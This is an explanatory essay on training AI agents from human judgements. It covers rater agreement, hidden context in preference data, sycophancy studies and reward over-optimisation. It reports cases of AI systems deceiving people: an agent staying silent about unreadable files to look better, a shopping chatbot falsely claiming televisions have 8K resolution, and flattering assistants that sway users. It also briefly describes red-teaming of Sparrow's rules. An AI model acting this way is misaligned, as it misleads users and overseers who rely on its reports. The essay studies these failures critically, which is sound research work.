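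The winning team combined trained image detectors with hand-written scripts. Another team, KAIROS, fitted a reward model to people's pairwise choices and scored −0.36, about level with the baseline. Teams had at most ten hours of human feedback and four days of computing for the final training, so this score is a poor guide to what the method can do with more. BASALT is much better evidence that human comparisons can rank agents than that agents can learn from them.

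*BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset of the judges' full answers. After naming a winner or a draw, each judge answered at least one question about what the players had concretely achieved and four to seven comparative ones, such as which player seemed more human-like. The judging took 273 hours, or a little over five minutes per pair including the viewing, and each viewing produced about nine comparisons. These showed, for example, that the winning entry came fairly close to people at creating a waterfall but did badly at choosing a good place for it and photographing it, a difference that an overall verdict would have hidden.

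### Sparrow: one rule at a time, with the evidence in view

DeepMind's 2022 chatbot Sparrow is the best-documented early attempt to train on people's judgments about separate rules. Sparrow answered factual questions and could search the web. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) wrote 23 short rules for it, including rules against making threats, offering financial advice and claiming to have feelings.

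People judged Sparrow in two ways. In one task, raters read an unfinished conversation and chose the best of several replies. If a reply drew on a web search, the rater saw the passage beside it and said whether the reply was plausible and whether the passage supported it. In the other task, a participant received a single rule, tried to talk Sparrow into breaking it, and then judged whether it had. The developers fitted one reward model to the choices and another to the judgments about rule-breaking. Training used the sum of the two models' scores, along with some automatic checks.

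When Sparrow gave evidence for a reply, raters judged the reply plausible and supported by the evidence 78% of the time. When people deliberately tried to make it break a particular rule, it did so in 8% of conversations. Both results are for a version that drafted eight replies each time and sent the one that the reward models scored highest. Violation rates varied widely between rules. Training did not reduce violations of the rules against stereotypes, insults, and medical or legal advice. The developers had collected less data on these rules, partly to protect raters from distressing material.

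A supported reply can still be false, because the rater compares it with the passage without checking whether the passage is true. In a separate, small check of ordinary conversations, some of the paper's authors looked up the facts and rated about 80% of Sparrow's answers true or mostly true. For the briefing, quoted passages would let a rater confirm a budget figure without opening the file, but they wouldn't help her notice that the agent had left out document 31.

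Glaese and colleagues also tested whether raters agree more when the questions are narrower. Two people independently judged each of 1,078 conversations against the specific harm rules and against one general rule, that the chatbot should say nothing harmful. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when people agree no more than chance and 1 when they always agree. Alpha was 0.37 for the general rule and 0.53 for the specific rules, after the researchers merged those verdicts into a single verdict on whether the chatbot had broken any of them. Agreement was clearly better with the specific rules, but still far from consensus.

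Keeping the verdicts separate also seemed to help the reward model. A model given the rule along with the conversation learned more from half of the training data than a general safety classifier did from all of it. The two models also differed in design and training, so the separate rules may not explain the whole difference.

Participants who probed the general rule found at least 19 conversations with harms that no specific rule on the list covered. People's overall choices between replies also sometimes conflicted with the rules. When the developers trained the chatbot on these choices alone, people liked its replies much better, but it broke more rules. Many of the people making those choices had never worked on the rule task, so they could pick a rule-breaking reply without knowing it.

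Sparrow's developers therefore needed both kinds of question. In the agreement study, each rater judged a conversation against at most five rules, to avoid fatigue, so checking it against all 23 would take five raters.

### Who should judge?

The person who asked for the briefing knows what it is for, who will be at the meeting, and which of the forty documents she has already seen, and nobody has to pay her for an opinion. But she hasn't read all the documents, so she can easily miss an omission. She also normally sees only one attempt and has little reason to compare eight.

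Paid annotators can compare eight responses, and a developer can train them, test them and give several of them the same pair. But they have to guess what the user needs, and they may lack the knowledge to judge the content. For example, Sparrow's raters often couldn't tell whether a source supported a statement, even after a tutorial and comprehension checks.

A domain expert is more likely to notice the clause but costs much more. The best recent evidence on expert judges comes from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on professional work in 44 occupations, from law and nursing to property and film. People in the relevant occupation read a request and its reference files, then ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work, some by AI models and some by human professionals. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

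The experts also gave reasons for their rankings, which show that a ranking alone can hide which qualities they preferred. Claude Opus 4.1 did best overall and was especially strong on formatting and layout, while GPT-5 was especially strong on accuracy. A developer who trained only on the rankings would reward some mixture of appearance and accuracy without knowing the proportions. The comparison was also not as blind as intended, because some models had recognisable styles and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

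An expert may not know what the user already knows or wants. A lawyer can say that the clause in document 31 matters legally, but not whether the person going to the meeting already knows about it. A developer could have the user write down beforehand what she knows and what she wants from the meeting, and give these notes to the expert along with the files.

### How often they agree

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) mentions a good deal of disagreement among judges in Anthropic's 2022 dataset of people's choices between chatbot replies, which many researchers have used to train reward models. In the second BASALT competition, judges declared a draw in 28% of comparisons at finding a cave and 44% at penning animals. The figure for 2021 was 80%. The organisers note that the fall may be due to the change from contractors to Mechanical Turk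 workers.

Experts also disagree. In METR's study, maintainers approved only 68% of the human-written patches that their projects had previously accepted. In GDPval, two experts who judged the same work agreed 70.8% of the time, with half an agreement counted when one called a tie and the other had a preference. An automated grader agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time.

If we set ties aside, two people who chose at random would agree half the time, so 70.8% is less impressive than it sounds. Suppose that one piece of work really is better and that each expert independently picks it with probability $p$. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

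$$p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

Setting this equal to 0.708 gives a $p$ of about 0.82, so each expert would choose the better work roughly four times in five. This estimate is too high if experts share blind spots, because two experts who miss the same clause agree and are both wrong.

Agreement in GDPval was highest for the weaker models, whose work the experts could easily tell from a professional's. This is a problem for training because the differences between an agent's attempts tend to become subtler as it improves. Judges' answers then become less reliable just when the developer needs them to make finer distinctions.

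### What a noisy answer is worth

Information theory gives a way to price this unreliability. If either of two briefings is equally likely to be the better one, a judge who is always right supplies one bit of information, the amount in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. A judge who is right with probability $p$ supplies

$$I(p) = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

A judge who picks the better attempt 70% of the time gives about 0.12 bits of information per answer, and one who does so 90% of the time gives about 0.53. The more accurate judge gives about four and a half times as much information per answer, so she is better value even if she charges four times as much. Below 70%, the information per answer falls quickly, to about 0.03 bits at 60% and zero at 50%.

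Getting one particular pair right takes even more answers. If three independent judges who are each right 70% of the time take a vote, the majority is right 78% of the time. Reaching 90% takes nine judges. A developer training a reward model may do better to collect those nine answers on nine different pairs, since the model can average out random mistakes across pairs. She may still need several votes on each pair to measure how good the finished agent is.

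By the same formula, a GDPval expert who is right 82% of the time provides about a third of a bit of information with each choice, which takes more than an hour to make. The expert's written reasons may well be more useful than the choice itself.

Two experts may disagree because one of them overlooked something or because they want different things from a briefing. In the second case neither is wrong, but the discussion so far has treated all disagreement as error. An agreement rate of 71% could result from either cause.

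To tell them apart, a developer can show the same person the pair again some weeks later. If she reverses her choice, it was probably a slip or a near-tie. If she repeats it, the developer can point out the clause in document 31 and ask once more. A rater who then switches to B had made a mistake, while one who still prefers A probably has different priorities. Some of Sparrow's raters also changed their minds. In about half of the cases where they had said beforehand that a reply should cite evidence but Sparrow cited none, they decided after reading the reply that it didn't need any.

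### When the majority is right about itself

A real difference in preference does more damage than an error when the stakes are unequal. Suppose that A leaves out the background to the dispute and B explains it. Of the people who use the agent, 60% know the background and are slightly better off with A, by 1 unit. The other 40% are new to the matter and can't follow the meeting without it, so A leaves them 5 units worse off. A wins the vote by 60 to 40. But the average effect of giving everyone A instead of B is

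$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times (-5) = -1.4.$$

The reward model sees only the votes, and quite different situations produce the same votes:

| Situation | Votes for A | Average effect of A |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains 1 from A, but 40% choose B by mistake | 60% | +1.0 |
| 60% gain 1 and 40% lose 0.5 | 60% | +0.4 |
| 60% gain 1 and 40% lose 5 | 60% | −1.4 |

More votes of the same kind would not help the developer tell which of these she is in.

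Siththaranjan and colleagues analyse this problem in general. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects a person's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as who the rater is, what she was trying to do, or a lapse of attention. Their main example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its customers come from well-off families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. Training on customers' choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which is slightly more convenient for the majority but means that some poorer students never learn how they could afford college.

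Their central theorem concerns the Bradley–Terry model, the standard way of turning choices into scores. It assumes unlimited data, with every pair of outputs compared equally often. The fitted scores then rank outputs by their Borda count, a voting rule that gives each output $a$ the average probability that a randomly drawn person prefers it to the alternatives:

$$\text{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} P(a \text{ preferred to } b),$$

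where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of outputs.

The ranking of A and B can therefore depend on what else is in the dataset. If we add a briefing C, which is B with a few typing errors, the 60% rank the three A, B, C, and the 40% rank them B, C, A. A now beats each of the others 60% of the time. B beats A only 40% of the time but beats C every time, an average of 70%. The reward model will score B above A, although nobody has changed their mind about those two. Here the result happens to be better for welfare, but a different third briefing could push the other way.

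The paper also proves that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, however many it has. But it shows that the usual method does rank outputs by average benefit if people's departures from the average follow the same well-behaved distribution for every output. Ordinary slips and mild differences of taste may therefore do little harm. The danger comes from outputs that matter far more to some people than to others, like the Pell Grant or the missing background.

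### Remedies for hidden context

Numerical scores can provide the information that choices lack. If people report how much each briefing helps them, a model fitted to the scores by least squares converges on the average benefit. This works only if a 5 out of 10 means the same thing to everyone. Users could also exaggerate their scores to gain influence. Choices can be manipulated too, since voters can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences under the Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that a system that gives full weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

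Their own proposal, distributional preference learning, has the reward model predict a range of scores for each output instead of one. In the simpler version, an output gets a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, and the probability that a person prefers $a$ to $b$ is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide spread warns the developer that something she hasn't recorded is affecting people's choices.

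The researchers tested the idea on the Anthropic data, in which half of the choices favor helpfulness and half favor harmlessness. They did not give the reward model information about which was which. They then tested it on pairs of replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply above the safe one in 25% of cases. A distributional model did so in 13% when each reply was scored by the low end of its range of predicted scores, and its accuracy on harmless questions fell only from 68% to 66%. Without using the low end, the distributional models did slightly worse than the ordinary one. The researchers tested only the reward models' scores and did not train a chatbot on them.

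Caution of this kind would favour B in the example, because people disagree about A. But it would favour B just as much if the minority lost only 0.5, since the votes would be the same. It also can't separate real differences between people from careless answers, because both widen the spread of answers.

If the developer can record the context, she can more simply ask users whether they know the background and give their answers to both the agent and the reward model. The agent can then write A for the 60% and B for the rest. Compared with giving everyone B, the average user gains 0.6 this way, but loses 1.4 if everyone gets A. This approach works only for differences that somebody has thought to ask about.

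### Why long attempts strain judges

In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, contractors compared clips of a second or two. BASALT's judges could watch two whole attempts in a few minutes. An agent's attempt at a software task can now run to about 131,000 tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token and 240 words a minute, reading it would take nearly seven hours, and comparing two that long would take most of two working days.

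Judges therefore tend to read the result and skip the log. GDPval's experts compared finished work and didn't need to follow how a model had produced it. That is reasonable if only the product matters, but some faults show only in the log. Suppose the agent skimmed the last fifteen files and guessed that they contained nothing important. If it guessed right, its briefing looks exactly like one by an agent that read them all, and it earns the same reward in less time.

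A person's feedback also depends on how much she knows and how tired she is, according to Metz and colleagues. A reward model normally has no information about either, so a judgment made at the end of a long afternoon counts as much as one made in the morning.

Even judging results alone takes a lot of expert time at this level. OpenAI collected nine comparisons per model on each of GDPval's 220 public tasks. At an hour per comparison, measuring one model once takes 1,980 hours, or about a year of one expert's working time. Training an agent would require new judgements every time its behaviour changed.

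Few people can do this work. OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of the professionals who applied to write tasks for GDPval. Even fewer people can judge the forty-document briefing, because a good judge must know the subject and have read these files. Someone who has just written the same briefing may be the quickest qualified judge, since she could compare the agent's version with her own in minutes. But a developer would have to find her before every task and ask her to keep a copy of the files as they were when she began.

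## Does feeling helped mean being helped?

The person who asked for the briefing will be at the meeting, which gives her an advantage over any hired judge. But if she comes out of it saying that the agent saved her evening, she could still be wrong. To know whether the agent helped, she would have to compare her day with one in which she read the forty documents herself. She can only guess how that day would have gone, and programmers in a similar position have guessed wrong.

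### Developers who thought they were faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran with the AI tools of February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers listed real tasks on large open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on it. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, though they could work without AI if they thought it wouldn't help. They completed 246 tasks of about two hours each.

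Before the study, the developers expected AI to shorten their work by 24%, and afterward they estimated that it had shortened it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. METR also asked economists and machine-learning experts to predict the result, and they expected AI to shorten the work by 39% and 38%, respectively.

The study had so few developers that the size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. But even if it were only 2%, the developers' belief would be wrong by more than 20 percentage points. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), which METR took from the developers' own reports for each task. So they could tell long tasks from short ones, but they had never seen the same task done both with and without AI.

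Screen recordings show that, with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, and reviewing the AI's output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Some of them said that working with AI took less effort, although Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that this explained the slowdown. If it did, AI helped the developers by making the work easier, even though it took longer.

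The result comes from people who knew their code extremely well and used early-2025 tools. Becker and colleagues warn against applying it to new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI could save a lot of time.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the time taken by 18% for the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the new recruits (15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable. Many developers refused to join because they would have had to do half of their work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed withheld some tasks from the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting issues that would take him twenty hours but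 that AI could finish in two.

AI probably helps most on the missing tasks, so the real saving is likely larger than the estimates. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. Some of this selection was already present in the first trial. One participant writes in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that he held back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, deliberately uses assumptions that favour large gains and estimates a speedup of about 20%.

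The refusals are hard to interpret. Someone who won't work without a tool, even for pay, evidently values it. But the developers in the first trial mistakenly believed their tools helped them, and someone with the same belief would refuse too. The people who refuse are also declining to join the experiment that could settle the question.

Asking people is still much easier, and their answers are more enthusiastic. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. The median estimates of how much more *valuable* their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. If a researcher uses AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of days, but wouldn't have built it otherwise, she gains much less than the difference in hours suggests. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value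 of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

### What the reader of the briefing can't see

The developers watched the tools at work and lacked only the comparison. Someone who judges an agent's briefing lacks the comparison too, and often hasn't seen everything the agent did. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse how this affects training on human choices.

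Let $\tau$ be the full record of an attempt and $R(\tau)$ its real value to the person. She sees only $O(\tau)$, which here is the finished briefing. From this she forms a belief $B(\tau' \mid O(\tau))$ about which attempts might have produced it, and she judges the briefing by the average value of those possibilities:

$$R_{\text{obs}}(\tau) = \sum_{\tau'} B(\tau' \mid O(\tau))\, R(\tau').$$

Her choices then follow the Bradley–Terry formula with $R_{\text{obs}}$ in place of the real value. The reward model learns how good attempts look to her, however many comparisons she makes.

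Suppose three of the forty files are damaged and won't open. A briefing based on all forty would be worth 10 to her. If the agent tells her about the three files, the briefing is worth 6, because she can ask a colleague for copies before the meeting. If the agent doesn't tell her, the briefing is worth 3, because she will go into the meeting believing she is prepared.

A trusting reader who sees no mention of unreadable files in a briefing is, say, 90% sure that the agent read everything, so she values the briefing at $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 3 = 9.3$. A suspicious reader who is only 20% sure values the same briefing at 4.4. The table also includes an agent that reads all forty files and uses half a page to prove it, which leaves less room for the subject of the briefing.

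| What the agent does | Real value | Trusting reader's judgement | Suspicious reader's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads all forty files, adds no note | 10 | 9.3 | 4.4 |
| Can't open three, reports it | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Can't open three, stays silent | 3 | 9.3 | 4.4 |
| Reads all forty files, proves it at length | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The trusting reader would choose the silent briefing over the honest one about 96% of the time, although it is worth half as much to her. She would prefer it whenever she was more than 43% sure that the absence of a note meant there was no problem. The suspicious reader rewards the honest report, but she also prefers a briefing with half a page of proof to a better one without it.

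Lang and colleagues call the trusting reader's problem *deceptive inflation*, in which the agent scores higher by making people overestimate its work. They call the suspicious reader's problem *overjustification*, in which the agent gives up real value to avoid being underestimated. They prove that whenever training on such judgements fails to produce the best behaviour, it produces at least one of these problems. The proof starts from the fact that an agent's average judged value equals its average real value, plus the average overestimate, minus the average underestimate. Suppose one agent looks best but a different one is best. The first has a higher judged value and a lower real value than the second, so it must cause more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. This can happen even if the agent does not intend to deceive.

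The theorem assumes that an attempt always looks the same to the judge and that she doesn't know how the agent usually behaves. If she knew exactly how often it kept quiet about unreadable files, she could discount its silence correctly on average.

A developer who knew what the reader saw and believed could try to correct for it. Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated judge in four very small software-installation problems. Ordinary training found the best behaviour in none of them, and the corrected version found it in three, once by luck. Even perfect knowledge of the reader's beliefs may not be enough, because the developer can infer only an average from her choices. A reader who valued a complete briefing at 9 and a briefing with concealed gaps at 12 would also give silence a score of $0.9 \times 9 + 0.1 \times 12 = 9.3$. Her choices would be the same as the trusting reader's,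 so the developer could not tell which of them was judging, even with unlimited data.

In this example, the log records that three files failed to open, so a program could easily put a warning beside the briefing. Skimming is harder to catch because the log looks much the same whether or not the agent took in the last fifteen files. Lang and colleagues suggest combining many quick judgements of the visible part with a few slower ones made with everything in view.

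### Assistants that take the user's side

A person who asks for advice about a quarrel knows much more about her own side than the other person's, and an assistant that just agrees with her doesn't help her understand the other side. Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery *sycophancy*. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how common it is and how it affects people.

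One study gave 11 widely used models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had voted that all of these writers were, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases. On ordinary requests for advice, human replies endorsed what the person had done 39% of the time, and the models did so 48% more often. Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, a Korean article on the study, argues that such differences are in percentage points, which would mean that the models endorsed the person about 87% of the time.

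Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, people imagined being in a dispute where the forum had found them at fault, then read a reply that either affirmed what they had done or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering chatbot.

Participants who received flattery felt more in the right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined disputes and 25% in the real ones. They were less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28%, 21% and 10%. Whether the reply was warm or neutral made no significant difference, nor did whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it. Flattery had a larger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective.

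In their preprint, which covers two of the three experiments, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that participants in both rated the quality of the flattering replies 9% higher. Participants also trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. Its replies mentioned the other person and that person's point of view less often, which the researchers suggest may explain why participants' intentions changed.

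It is unclear whether the flattered participants were worse off. In the imagined disputes, the standard was the vote of a Reddit forum, which reflects largely American norms. In the real conflicts, nobody had established who was at fault, and the researchers had deliberately asked for ambiguous cases, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The main measures were also ratings and intentions collected straight after the exchange, rather than whether people went on to apologise or repair their friendships. Lee mentions a more concrete but exploratory result, in which the share of people who apologised or admitted fault fell from 75% to 50%. The flattery did clearly change what people meant to do, and their ratings did not reveal this. HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) quotes a news release in which Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, said that users know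 that models flatter them but not that the flattery makes them more self-centred and dogmatic.

Users may approve less of an assistant after its developer removes the flattery. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared assistants with different personas on everyday tasks. Participants gave an objective assistant an average of 3.66 for respect and a strongly flattering one 4.47. The ordinary assistant, which had no special instructions to flatter, did not differ significantly from the flattering ones on respect, satisfaction or trust. A developer who compared only the ordinary assistant with the objective one would find that the objective one got lower ratings.

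In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) let people choose between styles of reply. Most preferred flattery because it made them feel understood, not because they thought the advice was better, so the wording of a rating question may matter. In the paper's three-week experiment, users of flattering AI became nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. They also became less satisfied with their real social lives, a change that a rating at the end of a single conversation could not have recorded.

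### Asking again after the event

If people judge badly because they can't foresee the consequences, a developer could wait and ask them later. The day after the meeting, the person who received the briefing knows whether anyone raised the clause in document 31 and whether she had an answer.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, set out why this should help. Someone who rates advice on the spot has to predict what will come of it, and the advice itself shapes her prediction. Let $U(s)$ be the benefit she can expect in a situation $s$. The difference between judging in advance and judging afterwards is then a difference in where $s$ comes from:

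$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}[U(s)], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}[U(s)].$$

Here $b$ is her belief about the world after talking to the assistant, and $P$ is a separate model of how the world is. An assistant can raise the foresight value by making her too optimistic. Nothing it says changes $P$, so it can raise the hindsight value only by leading her to a better decision.

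Waiting for real consequences would be slow, and exposing people to bad ones raises ethical problems, so Liang and colleagues simulate the consequences. In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), a language model predicts what the user would decide after the conversation and what would happen as a result. The judge sees the prediction before giving feedback.

They tried the method on chatbots that help people shop, choose a restaurant or pick a course. In one example from the shopping task, a customer wants a television with 8K resolution and has three to choose from. The chatbot can see a table of their features, but the customer can't. Buying an item that lacks the required feature scores −1, and buying nothing scores 0. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price paid, so the best possible score is 1. A larger language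 model simulated the customer, the judge and the world, and supplied 10,000 training comparisons for each task.

When the judge rated the conversation immediately, training steadily raised satisfaction while the customer's real benefit fell below zero. The chatbot learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when they did not. When the judge also saw the simulated outcome, satisfaction and real benefit rose together, and the chatbot said that none of the three televisions was suitable.

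Liang and colleagues then tested two trained shopping chatbots on 200 people. Participants received a requirement, questioned one of the chatbots, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the item or return it.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
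|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People first rated the two chatbots almost equally. For the one trained on immediate feedback, the researchers found no significant correlation between how satisfied people were at first and how well they had done. A developer who collected only initial ratings would have had no reason to prefer the chatbot that left far fewer people with regrets.

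Real people tested these chatbots, but the training feedback came from simulated people. The participants shopped to meet assigned requirements, choosing questions from a short menu and getting answers written in advance. Those who bought nothing learned nothing more, so a chatbot that talked them out of a good purchase would not have lowered their opinion of it. Similarly, if the briefing persuades its reader that the lease isn't worth raising, she may never find out what raising it would have achieved.

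### Late outcomes with many causes

Outside a simulated shop, outcomes can take months, and the advice is rarely their only cause. A meeting can go badly after an excellent briefing because the other side had already made up its mind. Suppose good briefings raise the chance of a successful meeting from 50% to 60%, which would be a large effect. By the usual statistical standards, a developer would need nearly 400 meetings with each kind of briefing to detect the difference reliably. Training compares individual attempts, and the result of one meeting is very weak evidence of how good the briefing was.

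Liang and colleagues use simulation to address the delay. It also reduces some of the noise, since a simulator can replay the same situation with different advice. They accept that the simulator will make mistakes but argue that its mistakes are less harmful than a rater's, because they don't depend on what the assistant says and so give it no incentive to mislead anyone. They also concede that a simple simulation may not capture long processes with complicated causes.

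The argument about mistakes seems right, but an error can be independent of the assistant's words and still teach the agent the wrong thing. If nobody in the simulated meeting mentions the lease, the agent will learn to leave it out. In the shop, simulating the outcome mostly meant looking up whether a television had 8K resolution. Simulating the meeting would require recognizing that the clause in document 31 matters, which the person judging the briefing failed to notice. A developer might do better to give the simulator all forty files and have it play an opponent who searches them for awkward questions. That would test the briefing against the documents, though not against what the real participants know and want.

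Hindsight also works best where failure is obvious. A customer who needed 8K and didn't get it can see that the advice was bad without comparing it to other advice. But the developers in METR's study still thought AI had made them faster when they gave their final estimates, after finishing the work and recording their own times. After the meeting, the person with the briefing will know whether the clause caught her out, but not whether she would have done better by spending the evening with the files.

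## What happens when an agent is trained hard for human approval?

Approval is a good guide at first, because most of what people approve of is good work. But training on approval changes which faults are left. Suppose the agent writes a hundred briefings before this training. Sixty are sound. Thirty have faults any reader would notice, such as contradictory totals or a jumbled page. Ten read well but omit the clause in document 31. The reader rejects the thirty and approves the other seventy.

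If training taught the agent to write only the kinds of briefing she approved, in the same proportions, the share of faulty ones would fall from 40% to 14%. But she would catch none of the remaining faulty briefings, compared with three-quarters before training, even though she would be reading just as carefully.

Training for human approval can favour errors that reviewers miss, even if nobody intends it to. It makes approved behaviour more likely, whether the reviewer approved because the work was good or because she missed something. Bowkis and colleagues expect that when agents do safety research, even if none of them sabotages the work, the remaining errors will be mostly those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

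Harder training can make matters worse. Suppose that omitting the clause leaves room for a clearer introduction, so the reader gives those ten briefings 9 out of 10, the sound ones 8 and the visibly faulty ones 3. When training maximises the score minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the best possible policy has a simple form:

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

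Each output's original probability grows or shrinks according to its score $r(y)$, and a smaller penalty $\beta$ exaggerates the differences. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use this formula as an idealised version of reinforcement learning with a drift penalty. For the hundred briefings it gives:

| Penalty $\beta$ | Average score | Sound | Visibly faulty | Omits the clause |
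|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 6.6 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 8.1 | 76% | 3% | 21% |
| 1 | 8.3 | 69% | 0.2% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 8.6 | 45% | almost none | 55% |

The average score rises from row to row, but the share of sound briefings rises and then falls. Light training mostly removes the visibly faulty briefings. Once those are gone, the agent can raise its score only by replacing sound briefings with ones that omit the clause.

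### The over-optimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall at OpenAI. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its scores as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels, and then optimised language models against the smaller models' scores.

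The smaller model's score kept climbing, while the true reward climbed and then fell. Under reinforcement learning it followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})},$$

where $d$ is the square root of the divergence from the starting model. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from fitting the curve to the data, so this $\beta$ is not the drift penalty. The formula probably fails very close to $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite.

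With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the true reward peaks at 1.36 when $d$ is about 2.7. It falls to 0.98 at $d = 5$, and at about $d = 7.4$ the gain is zero. Beyond that, the trained model is worse than the one the developer started with. In general, the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the true reward is $\beta d$, and the gain falls to zero $e$ (about 2.7) times as far from the start.

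The result is very sensitive to $\beta$. If $\beta$ falls to 0.25, the peak moves to $d \approx 20$ and rises to about 5. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$ in these experiments, while $\alpha$ hardly changed. More comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

It may seem that random error in the reward model would be enough to explain the fall, but it isn't. Suppose the score is the true value plus independent, normally distributed noise. The expected true value then rises with the score at the rate

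$$\frac{\text{Var(true value)}}{\text{Var(true value)} + \text{Var(noise)}}.$$

If the two variances are equal, each extra point of score brings half a point of real improvement, so raising the score further never lowers real quality. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where length helps.

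The researchers also found that larger language models gained less from the training, but their true reward peaked at almost the same distance. A drift penalty had much the same effect as stopping early, although the researchers warn that this could depend on their settings. The penalty did not raise the true reward at a given distance.

They also tested WebGPT's simpler method of submitting the highest-scored of $n$ answers. The curve for this method was $d(\alpha - \beta d)$. They chose this formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers and then checked it on up to 60,000, which makes it more convincing than a formula fitted after the fact.

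The main limitation of these experiments is that the "human" was right by definition. The curve describes what happens when a reward model imitates its raters imperfectly. Gao and colleagues point out that it doesn't cover the case in which the raters are wrong. Even a perfect copy of the briefing reader's judgement would give a 9 to the briefing without the clause.

### More comparisons, slowly diminishing returns

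Some newer methods train a language model directly on people's choices, without fitting a separate reward model, but they also over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits these methods when GPT-4's preferences stand in for the true reward. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the evidence supports the rise and fall more strongly than the exact formula. Correcting for answer length did not stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

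Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of human data. Aouad and colleagues propose one. If a developer has $M$ comparisons and allows the model a divergence of at most $K$, the gain it can achieve grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}.$$

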